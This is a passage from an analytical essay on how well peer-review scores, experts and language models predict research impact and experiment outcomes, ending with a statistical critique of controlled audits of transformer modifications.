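Here y_ij is reviewer j's score for paper i, f_i is the part of the score common to everyone who reviews the paper, b_j is reviewer j's general generosity or severity, and ε_ij is reviewer j's personal opinion of paper i. Fitting this model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for f_i, 0.24 for b_j and 1.27 for ε_ij. A conference can correct for b_j, but half of the remaining variance (1.27 out of 2.55) comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share.

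They call f_i "objective quality", which overstates what it measures, because reviewers can share a prejudice. They note that two committees that accepted papers for the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and still be wrong about which papers were good.

The model may also underestimate the disagreement. It implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers, which Cortes and Lawrence consider consistent with the observed correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel out some of the personal opinion and raise the correlation to 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced each other during discussion, so their scores were not independent.

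### What the scores predicted seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence compared the average review scores of the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 with the logarithm of their later citations. Taking the logarithm stops a few famous papers from dominating the result. The correlation was 0.051 with a standard error of 0.049, so they could not distinguish it from zero. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of them published elsewhere. For those 680, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. But the most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

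A reviewer can reasonably give a high quality score to a sound paper that few people will ever need, so the 2014 review form asked about impact separately. Reviewers gave a 2 to work that was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact on part of the community, and a 1 to incremental work. Among accepted papers, this rating had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, which is weak but higher than the quality score's. A two-value scale leaves little room for a strong correlation, and the two committees did not agree much about impact either (0.27).

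Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had the highest correlation with citations, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts more citations. The difference between 0.25 and 0.16 is within the margin of error, so confidence may not be the better of the two predictors.

### Acceptance and restriction of range

In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found a much higher correlation, 0.46, between scores and citation rates across all papers submitted to ICLR 2020. When papers were grouped by outcome, the correlation was far lower: 0.17 among posters (ordinary accepted papers), 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers, and about zero among the 107 spotlights and the 48 orals. They counted citations in the year of the conference, so they measured early attention more than lasting importance.

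This is partly because acceptance itself raises citations. An accepted paper usually appears in print sooner, and its authors present it to thousands of potential readers. Two equally good papers might fall just above and just below the acceptance line. If acceptance helps the first get 30 citations while the second gets 15, scores will appear to predict citations even though the reviewers saw no real difference. The size of this effect can't be measured from the NeurIPS experiments, because the organizers accepted nearly every paper that either committee wanted. That left almost no rejected papers to compare with the accepted ones among those the committees disagreed about.

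The correlations within each group would be lower even if acceptance had no effect on citations. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, so the differences between their scores are small. The other influences on citations, such as the topic, the timing and the authors' fame, still vary about as much as before, and they drown out what the score can explain. If r is the correlation among all papers, the correlation within a group selected by score is roughly

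r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of scores within the group divided by the spread among all papers. When a conference accepts the top quarter of a bell-shaped distribution, u is about 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones.

Applied to the overall figure of 0.46, the formula gives about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. Tran and colleagues observed 0.17 and 0.22. Restriction of range explains most of the drop among accepted papers and nearly half of it among rejected ones, and exposure from acceptance probably explains much of the rest. Tran and colleagues attributed most of the overall trend to exposure, which seems too strong.

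The same reasoning applies to the 2014 result. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers corresponds to about 0.30 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, about two standard errors below 0.15. This is some evidence that scores really are less informative among the better papers, but weaker evidence than the contrast between 0.22 and 0.05 suggests.

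Other studies fit this pattern. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.568 between human scores and citations for 126 papers, but the sample includes both accepted and rejected submissions. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) finds only a weak relationship among accepted papers with at least one citation. Anyone who quotes a correlation between review scores and impact should therefore say which papers were sampled.

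*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by comparing papers from the same author, which removes most of the effect of fame. At ICML 2023, the researchers asked authors with several submissions to rank them before seeing any reviews, and then counted citations over 16 months. Among an author's accepted papers, the one with the best review score averaged 25.6 citations and the one with the worst averaged 17.6, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper the author ranked highest averaged 27.4, and the one ranked lowest averaged 13.8. Among rejected papers, review scores made almost no difference (10.0 against 9.2), which does not fit the pattern from 2014. The rejected papers that authors ranked highest again got about twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest.

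Authors may know their work better than reviewers do. They may also promote their favorite paper harder. Su and colleagues adjusted for self-citation and for how early a preprint appeared, but those adjustments would not capture every talk and social media post. Reviewers did miss some highly cited papers. ICML rejected 7 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, and the most-cited paper, with 979, had a final score of 5 out of 10 and was accepted only as a poster.

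### Scores and disruption

Reviewers might predict citations poorly but still recognize work that changes the direction of a field. Huang tested this in July 2026 on the 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, using a newer alternative to the CD index that follows chains of citations beyond a paper's immediate neighbors.

The method begins with a network in which each ICLR paper links to the ICLR papers it cites. A program takes many random walks along these links and treats each walk as a sentence, with papers in place of words. A technique taken from word2vec then gives each paper i two vectors: a past vector p_i, which represents the work it builds on, and a future vector f_i, which represents the work that builds on it. The disruption value is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

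Δ_i = 1 − (f_i · p_i) / (|f_i| |p_i|)

The measure is 0 when the vectors for the research a paper came from and the research that followed it point the same way, and 1 when they are at right angles. A paper therefore gets a high value if the two bodies of research have little in common. The measure reached an AUC of 0.83 at picking out the most-cited 2% of submissions, compared with 0.60 for the CD index.

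Papers' average review scores were unrelated to their disruption values, with a correlation of −0.003. According to a caption in Huang's paper, this correlation covers only the 8,586 accepted papers, which would restrict the range of scores, but the published p-values match a sample of all 22,302 papers that have a disruption value. Restricted range can't explain the whole result anyway, because the average disruption value was 0.760 for accepted papers and 0.762 for rejected ones.

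There are better reasons to doubt what this null result says about reviewers. The network includes only ICLR papers, so a submission that transformed work at other conferences or in industry gets no credit for it. Huang also found that 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared in any index. The ones that did were probably better than average, so the comparison sets the accepted papers against the strongest of the rejected ones. (It is not entirely clear which ones, since the paper gives disruption values for 13,716 rejected submissions but counts only 7,167 as having reappeared.)

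The measure is also unstable for individual papers. Two ways of generating the random walks, with the same settings, produced rankings that correlated at about −0.15. Even when Huang changed only the random seed, the rankings correlated at just 0.55. Reviewers could not reliably predict a ranking that changes this much when someone recomputes it.

Some landmark papers also rank low. "Score-Based Generative Modeling through SDEs", an award-winning 2021 paper on diffusion models, is at the 26th percentile because later researchers stayed close to the work it had built on. By Huang's measure, vision transformers, state-space models and diffusion models are among the topics that reviewers overvalued most. But companies have since adopted state-space layers and diffusion models, and by that standard the reviewers who favored them seem to have judged well.

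Huang suggests that conferences select for rigor, immediate contribution and fit, and does not conclude that peer review has failed. That reading is sensible, because the study shows that reviewers favor different qualities from those this measure captures, but not that they fail to recognize important work.

### ReviewGuard and the papers that reviewers turned down

Reviewers may also be missing information that is there in the text. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, tried to extract it with a language model (this is a different Huang). They took Qwen2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to write reviews. They then trained it further with a reward for ratings that matched later citations:

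R = 10 − 1.8·|r − ĉ| + B

where r is the model's rating, ĉ is the paper's citation count divided by 5 and capped at 10, and B is a bonus of 4 points for giving at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

The main test used the 1,000 most-cited of 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. ReviewGuard's ratings correlated with citations at 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human scores. On all 2,365 papers, its correlation was 0.612. Even on these figures, ReviewGuard would have missed about nine in ten of the high-impact papers, because it rated only 10.2% of them 7 or higher. Human reviewers rated 1.8% of them that high.

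The model's training data may have shown which papers became famous. Qwen2 came out in 2024, and four of the five successes that Rasool and colleagues highlight are papers submitted to ICLR 2024 the previous autumn. One is MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text. Human reviewers gave it 5.25 on average, ReviewGuard gave it 7.7, and it went on to collect 1,618 citations. But ReviewGuard's review describes MMBench as already a "de-facto standard benchmark", which nobody could have learned from a new submission. In training, the model had either picked up the paper's later reputation or learned to invent praise.

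Rasool and colleagues checked that the test papers were absent from their own training data, but this check does not cover the data Qwen2 had already been trained on. A fair test would use only papers that became public after the base model's training data ends. The one highlighted paper from ICLR 2025 received a 5.8, though a single case is weak evidence.

Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. When Rasool and colleagues sorted the 1,000 rejected papers into ten groups by citations, the average human score was 5.32 in the top group, whose papers averaged 214 citations, and 5.06 in the bottom group, whose papers averaged about 6. That difference seems too small for a correlation of 0.492 between human scores and citations. ReviewGuard's correlation was only 0.461, even on the validation papers that the researchers used to choose its settings. The most believable figure may be the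 human correlation of 0.18 among highly cited accepted papers, which is close to the 0.17 that Tran and colleagues found for posters. ReviewGuard is not yet good evidence that a paper's future can be predicted from its text.

### What to infer from a high, low or split score

A high score suggests that a paper is competent and will probably get the attention that comes with acceptance. It is much less useful for choosing among accepted papers. With a correlation of 0.17, the higher-scoring of two posters gets more citations about 56% of the time. None of these studies looked at architecture papers separately or measured whether companies adopted the work, so a forecaster who applies the figures to a new architecture is extrapolating.

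A low score is somewhat more informative. Huang found that rejected papers within half a point of the typical accepted score had a median of 9 citations, compared with 5 for those that scored lower. A forecaster can reasonably lower the odds for a paper with uniformly poor reviews, but a narrow rejection deserves much less weight because another committee might well have accepted the paper.

There is only weak evidence for the common belief that divided review scores are a sign of bold work. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, grouped ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2019 by how much their scores varied, and found that highly cited papers tended to have more divided reviews. They compared only group averages, which one famous paper can raise, and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. They also did not adjust for the average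 score. Reviewers often agree that a paper is poor, so the groups with divided scores may have been cited more because they contained fewer bad papers. Huang found no relationship between divided scores and disruption, but the disruption measure is so noisy that this is only weak evidence against a link.

On this evidence, a split among reviewers should raise a forecast of a paper's importance only slightly, if at all. The reasons for the split are more useful. A forecaster can follow up a doubt that an experiment could settle, like the one about capsule networks, but can do little with a dispute over novelty, like the one among the transformer's reviewers.

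## Whether experts and language models can predict which research idea will work

Someone deciding what to build has to judge an idea from its description, without the results that conference reviewers see in a finished paper. Several recent studies test how well people and language models can do this, but they cover three different kinds of prediction: which of two ideas will score better in an experiment, what a field will study next, and which ideas will still matter years later.

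An idea can do well in experiments and attract research without being widely used. Capsule networks, for example, did well on distorted digits and attracted many studies but few users. A forecaster who is good at predicting one of these outcomes may therefore be poor at predicting another.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of the first question from conference papers on language, vision, robotics and machine learning in general. It took four steps:

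1. A language model extracted each paper's research goal, the methods it compared and their results.
2. The model described each method without mentioning any results. For older methods that a paper used as a comparison, it worked from the original publication, because authors often describe their rivals briefly or unfairly.
3. The researchers paired methods only within a single paper, since results from different papers may reflect different data or settings.
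4. The method that was ahead on more benchmarks counted as the winner. The researchers dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

Sixteen students then checked the pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. That left 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends.

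Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 other pairs. They also gave it a search tool that found related papers from before the cutoff date and summarized them in full. This system chose the winner in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe these scores as no better than guessing.

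That description depends on the scoring. Each model compared the same two ideas in both orders, and its answer counted as wrong if its choice changed. Choosing at random each time would score 25%, while choosing the same idea both times without any insight into which was better would score 50%. A score of 52% may therefore reflect some predictive ability or none, depending on how often the model's two answers agreed.

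For the human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 of the pairs, with five assigned to each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for these results and for a later test on unpublished ideas.

| Forecaster | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
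|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 21 of 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% |

The sample is too small to show that experts have no skill. A true accuracy far above 63% is unlikely, but 40% and 60% would both fit the data. Wen and colleagues say that their system beat the experts "by a large margin", which was seven pairs. The experts and the system judged the same 45 pairs, so the significance of the gap depends on how many pairs only one of them got right. The gap passes the usual 5% threshold only if there were nine or fewer such pairs. If their errors were unrelated, there would have been about 23.

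The 60% for the best expert on each topic is even less informative, because Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs on each topic, the best of the five would get about 69% right on average. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than coin-flippers would. An expert's answer matched the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five independent coin flips. The coin-flip figure is above 50% because each flip counts toward the majority it is compared with.

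The system's own accuracy on published pairs is much better established, because 1,585 pairs give an interval of about 75% to 79%.

Wen and colleagues also found that the experts often favoured the more mathematically complex idea when it was the weaker one, though this rests on a subset of the 45 pairs and is only suggestive. The system had a milder form of the same bias. It was right on 80% of pairs when the more mathematical idea won and 74% when it lost. When one idea offered a new architecture or training strategy tailored to a task and the other improved an existing model, the gap was wider, with 83% right when the tailored idea won and 65% when it lost. A similar comparison for novel architectures gave 81% and 74%. Such a system is therefore likely to be somewhat too favourable to new architectures.

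### The trouble with published pairs

Authors usually report that their own method won, so a model that could tell which of the two descriptions was the authors' own might score well without judging either idea. Wen and colleagues took some precautions against this. Their system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, so it was not simply choosing the newer method. But they do not report how often a paper's own method won. If it won 80% of the time, always choosing it would be more accurate than the system, which scored 77%.

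The test on unpublished ideas avoids part of this problem. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of 35 new prompting methods, and neither the ideas nor the results had appeared online, so no model could have seen them in training. Wen and colleagues compared each method with a baseline and dropped the ties. The system got 21 of the remaining 33 right, which is encouraging, but the confidence interval includes 50%, and judging the result again requires knowing how often the new method won.

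Published papers also leave out most of the ideas that failed. In Wen's test, one of the two ideas always wins, whereas a research group may have a hundred ideas of which ten would work. If a forecaster is right 77% of the time about both good and bad ideas, it will approve about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 21 of the 90 bad ones. Only 27% of the ideas it approves will work, which is far below 77% but still a useful improvement on the 10% of all the group's ideas that would work.

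Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took their pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods from many papers on one benchmark. This reduces the bias toward the method a paper proposes. But a method can lead a leaderboard because of more data or more careful tuning, a problem that Wen and colleagues had avoided.

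They collected 11,488 pairs and trained Qwen3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They scored answers in both orders, as Wen and colleagues had. Fine-tuning on the correct answers raised the model's accuracy from about 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and a prediction several times for each pair, and training strengthens the attempts that end in the right answer. These versions scored between 69% and 73%.

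These figures are weak evidence about forecasting. Mule and colleagues split the ideas at random within each period, so the test ideas were no newer than the training ideas. On non-NLP pairs from papers published in 2024 or later, plain fine-tuning and GPT-5 each scored 46%, and the best reinforcement-learning version scored 49%. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues built, the same reinforcement-learning version scored 67.5%, compared with 63.4% for plain fine-tuning and 77% for Wen's own system.

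The version that transferred best also produced poor explanations. They got shorter during training and often based a choice on one idea being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A forecaster who uses such a model should probably ignore its explanations.

### Fresh experiments and pilot runs

Running new experiments is the surest way to keep published results out of a test. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this in October with models close to the frontier. Three language models proposed changes to working solutions for eight old data-science competitions, then implemented and ran them. Five models predicted the score after each of 269 changes, seeing the code but not the result.

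Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. The weakest model, Kimi K3, managed 69%. The researchers had asked the models that proposed the changes to make half of them look reasonable but worsen the score, and about three quarters of all the changes had the intended effect. Someone who knew only which changes were meant to fail would therefore have scored about 74%, so 82% is a moderate improvement on that.

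Predicting the size of a change was harder. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared 49% of their variation with the outcomes. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest gives √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from choosing the best idea every time.

In Bansal and colleagues' tests, when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change was about 80% as large on average. This figure is the slope of actual change against predicted change, which equals R² divided by the slope of predicted change against actual change (0.49/0.61). It is below 1 for all five models, so a user should shrink the models' predictions a little rather than enlarge them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, because predicted change rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change, even for Opus 5.5. But any imperfect forecaster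 will seem too cautious about the changes that turned out to be large, and a user has only the prediction to go on.

The study used small problems, limited each run to 15 minutes, ran each change only once, and included no human comparison. It is better evidence about routine engineering than about new architectures.

A quick trial run seems to improve predictions more than additional thought does. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of candidate solutions from the records of AI research agents. They counted a candidate as better if it, or a later refinement of it, reached the higher score. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose the better candidate in 65% to 67% of pairs, where chance was 50%. Combining all three models' reasoning raised this to 69%.

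When GPT-5 could run small pilot experiments for five minutes on one graphics processor, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. It reached 82.8% with half an hour and 84.0% with four hours, so most of the benefit came from the first five minutes. This supports Hendrycks and Woodside's view that running an experiment usually beats reasoning about its outcome. It also suggests that the experiment can be quite small, at least when the full problem is small too. These results don't show whether a small trial can predict how an architecture will behave in a very large model.

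Language models also predict better when given the results of earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 results of changes to the training or running of mostly small language models for *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, a study led from Amazon. They had thirteen language models rank changes to one system with 100 million parameters, without showing them the results of those changes. Without any past results, the best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the true order. With 320 results from the same system, even the worst model reached 0.64, and the best reached 0.90. Making one model reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

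Results from other systems helped less, but they still raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. They can also lead to wrong predictions. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve a system called Nanochat because similar changes had helped elsewhere, but Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any past results, presumably because it could read Nanochat's existing settings.

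A laboratory that records its failed experiments should be able to predict its next results better than an outsider with the same language model, because outsiders mostly see the experiments that worked.

### What a field will study next

In Science4Cast, published in 2023, Mario Krenn and colleagues built a network of about 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 artificial intelligence papers, linking two concepts whenever they appeared in the same title or abstract. The task was to predict which unlinked concepts researchers would later combine. Of the ten methods compared, the most successful used carefully chosen features of the network instead of training a neural network to learn everything from the raw links. Correct predictions were clearly possible, but a new link shows only that somebody wrote about two concepts together, and the combination may have failed.

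Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models for written ideas instead of links. Their test, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly cutoff dates. A model reads papers on a topic from before the cutoff and proposes five ideas. A second model then checks whether papers from roughly the next three months address the same problem with a similar method.

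The best result came from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. When it first condensed the recent literature into a paragraph, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 95% of cases. GPT-4.1 reached 76% with the same procedure and 49% when it worked directly from recent abstracts. However, a single match is easy to get when a topic has an average of 313 later papers. Of all Qwen2.5's ideas, 55% matched a later paper of their own.

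Broad forecasts also match later papers more easily. A forecast of "more efficient attention for long texts" would come true in almost any quarter. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general the forecasts were, on a scale from 0 to 12, without seeing the later papers. With the condensed literature, GPT-4.1's forecasts averaged 3.6 and Qwen2.5's averaged 6.5. Among the forecasts they sampled, the broadest matched later papers 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%. Qwen2.5 kept most of its lead under a stricter matching rule, but broad forecasts can pass that rule too, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from foresight.

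The matching is uncertain, because human raters in an earlier version of the study barely agreed on which papers matched which ideas (a kappa of 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues also could not rule out that some models had seen the later papers in training, and they did not test the strongest current models. Their results show that language models can describe the direction of a busy field in general terms, but not yet that a model can name a specific advance before it happens.

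There is some direct evidence that a model can be good at choosing which approach will work but poor at predicting when an advance will happen. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, questioned six models about 4,760 advances in eight scientific disciplines. When GPT-5.4 had to choose which of four approaches would solve a problem, it was right 79% of the time on advances made after its training data ended. No model scored above 53% on whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

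The format of the questions may partly explain the contrast. The multiple-choice version assumes that one of the approaches will succeed. In the yes-or-no version, the false statements are altered copies of real findings, so the answer can depend on a detail that hardly anyone could foresee. Even so, a model that can choose the likely approach should not be trusted to predict whether the advance will happen at all.

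### What will still matter in years

For the third question, researchers have mostly measured importance by citations. *MIRAI* (2026) cites a model by Hirako and colleagues whose predictions for computational linguistics papers had a rank correlation of 0.436 with actual citation counts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) treats judgement as the ability to predict which of two papers will get more citations, and presents a model trained to do this from titles, abstracts and dates. A model that predicts citations well may still not predict which ideas will last, because a paper on a well-known topic can attract citations either way.

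Hindsight is a greater danger here than in the other two tasks, because a paper's importance takes years to emerge, and by then language models' training data usually covers it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, ask models to score papers from 1996 to 2023 in six disciplines, none of which is machine learning. Citations are the largest part of the correct score, at 29.5%, and journal prestige makes up another 15.3%. In some versions of the test, models can also consult citation databases. A high score would show that a model can recognize or look up an established reputation, which a forecaster judging a new architecture cannot do.

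A fair test would record forecasts before the papers had gained a reputation and then wait several years. When the question is whether an idea works, Wen's cutoff date and Bansal's fresh experiments make a fair test possible without the long wait, because an experiment can finish in minutes or weeks. We can only find out what companies will still be using in 2031 by waiting.

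## Checking a claimed improvement in a controlled comparison

When a new architecture appears, usually the only experiment available is the one in its own paper. That experiment is weak evidence because the people who proposed the architecture also chose the rival, the benchmarks and the settings. A controlled comparison changes one thing and keeps the data, compute and training settings the same. Two groups have run such comparisons on long lists of changes to the transformer. Narang, Chung and colleagues, mainly at Google, published theirs in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the comparison with larger models and mostly newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). Their measurements also show how easily an ordinary paper can report a gain that isn't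 real.

### How a paper can find a gain that isn't there

Authors tend to spend longer adjusting their own method than the baseline, the existing model they compare it with. The extra adjustment can improve results more than the new method itself does. When Narang and colleagues tried 25 settings for one design, its loss fell by 0.135, from 2.40 to 2.265. The best new activation function (the simple non-linear step inside a layer) improved on their baseline by only 0.055 at the same stage of training.

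The new method may also use more compute. In the same study, a mixture of softmaxes, which blends several sets of output probabilities, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821. But it trained so slowly that the baseline could have completed over 50% more steps in the same time.

A gain can also come from luck, because a random seed determines a network's starting parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained one baseline with three seeds, and its average scores on twelve tasks were 48.15%, 48.20% and 48.53%. Someone who ran a useless change three times, ran the baseline once and reported the best of the three results could easily show a gain of 0.3 points.

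Scores on individual benchmarks vary far more than their average. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on a different make of chip, the average changed by 0.01 points, but the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 2.9 points, and the score on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell by 2.1. An author who chose to report only one benchmark could therefore have shown either a gain or a loss.

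A sensible order for the checks puts the cheap ones first. The first five need only the paper.

1. Compare the baseline's score with what other people get from a similar model. A weak baseline makes everything look good.
2. Check that both models had the same data, training compute and tuning effort, and compare running time as well as FLOP.
3. Look for repeated runs, and compare the gain with the noise floor, the variation that comes from seeds alone.
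4. Count how many changes and benchmarks the authors tried.
5. Look at downstream evaluation as well as loss.
6. Find a test by someone else in different code, and make sure they tested the same change.
7. Repeat the comparison with a larger model.

### The 2021 audit

Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase. Their baseline was a transformer with 223 million parameters, slightly updated from the 2017 design. They pretrained each version on the same text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each version separately on translation. They kept settings fixed almost throughout, and kept either the parameter count or the computation close to the baseline's where they could.

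Their results table has 51 altered models, counting variants of the same idea. Only 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, and only 8 of those by more than 0.02. Five of the eight were versions of a gated linear unit, which multiplies two transformations of its input so that one can switch the other on or off. The other three were a mixture of experts, a simplified version of it called the Switch Transformer, and a large memory that the model searches. All three have many more parameters than the baseline.

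Narang and colleagues sorted the changes that helped into three kinds. Some were small, such as a new activation function or a simpler form of normalization. Others added parameters or ran more slowly. The rest came from people working in the codebase that the study used.

That last group could mean either that the code favored designs developed in it or that the inventors were good. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of both the transformer paper and this study, had worked on the gated units and the mixture of experts. Later events support the second explanation for those designs. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues used a baseline that includes gated units and the simpler normalization, and they describe this baseline as standard in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. A forecaster in 2021 could have done well by betting on the changes that held up in this study.

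To explain why so many changes failed, Narang and colleagues considered whether their code was unusual, their tasks were unrepresentative, the changes needed tuning, or they had implemented the changes badly. They thought the most likely explanation was that most improvements depend on the code and tasks of the original paper. Their evidence against the alternatives is uneven. They asked the developers of twelve methods to check the new code, and the six who replied all approved it, which leaves the other six unchecked. They tested tuning on only one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only 2 of the 25 new settings beat the first attempt, and none matched the baseline.

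### The Tencent audit

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes against a baseline, which they count as a 20th method. They chose the changes to cover the main parts of a transformer, and each had to have a published result at half a billion parameters or more. Because the changes are not a random sample from new papers, the share that succeeded does not show how often changes in new papers succeed in general.

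The main models had 1.2 billion parameters and were each trained on about 23 billion tokens, with the same data, optimizer and learning rate. FLOP per training step differed by at most 0.13%. The main measure was the average score on twelve tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and reading.

Three baseline runs averaged 0.4829, with a standard deviation of 0.00208. Zhao and colleagues used that as the noise floor and expressed every result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a changed model and the baseline's average. The best result came from Softpick, a change to the way attention assigns weights. Ordinary attention uses a function called softmax to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In Zhao and colleagues' version of Softpick, the model then subtracts the average weight and sets anything negative to zero. With four words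 and weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, the average is 0.25 and the new weights are 0.35, 0.05, 0 and 0. Softpick scored 0.4922, so

z = (0.4922 − 0.4829) / 0.00208 = 4.47

Six of the 19 changes had z-scores above +2, six had z-scores below −2, and seven fell in between. If we knew the noise exactly, a change with no effect would score outside ±2 about 5% of the time. Even then, 19 such changes would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁹). The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance, by the number of tests. Softpick's p-value rises from about 0.000008 to 0.00015. HybridNorm, which normalizes before the attention step but after the feed-forward step, goes from 0.0014 to 0.027. QK-Norm, which normalizes the vectors that attention compares, goes from 0.012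 to 0.23 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. After the correction, only Softpick and HybridNorm remain significant improvements, and five of the six changes that scored below −2 remain significantly worse.

| Change | Validation loss | Task average, 1.2 billion | z | Difference from baseline, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% | +4.5 | +0.95 points |
| HybridNorm | not given | 49.0% | +3.2 | failed to train |
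| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8% | +2.5 | +1.4 points |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% | 0 | – |
| HyperConnections | not given | 46.3% | −9.8 | failed to train |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% | −29.5 | −6.7 points |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% | −29.9 | failed to train |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% | −77.7 | −18.0 points |

These p-values are too low because they were calculated as if 0.00208 were the true standard deviation, when it is an estimate from three runs. The true value could plausibly be anything from half to six times that estimate. Under a t-test, which allows for this uncertainty, a useless change tested once would land beyond ±2 about 23% of the time, so we should expect about four such results among 19 useless changes. Zhao and colleagues ran Softpick with three seeds and got a t-test p-value of 0.0053, which rises to about 0.10 when multiplied by 19 to correct for the number of changes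 tested. HybridNorm had only one run at this size, and its p-value would be about 0.11 even before this correction.

The baseline's noise may also be a poor estimate of a changed model's noise. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) describes five runs each of a small transformer and of versions with some residual connections removed. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.012 for the intact model and 0.355 for one of the altered versions.

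Softpick probably helped a little in this setting. All three of its runs scored higher than all three baseline runs, and the second and third were new tests of a change that had apparently already been picked out as promising. The evidence for HybridNorm is much weaker.

Zhao and colleagues tried to train 13 models at 3 billion parameters, including the baseline, and ten finished. HybridNorm broke down with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, so this was probably not bad luck. Seven promising changes, including Softpick, beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although their ranking changed considerably.

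All seven changes beat the 3-billion-parameter baseline, but that baseline was run only once. If that run was unlucky, every change would look better by the same amount. The gains were on average more than twice as large as at 1.2 billion parameters, which either an unlucky baseline or real gains that grow with scale could explain. Running the baseline two more times would have done more to distinguish these explanations than testing two more changes.

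### When loss and task results disagree

Sigmoid attention had a validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but it scored 16 points lower on the tasks. AttnRes, which replaces the simple addition of layer outputs with a learned mixture, had a far worse loss but scored 10 points higher than sigmoid attention.

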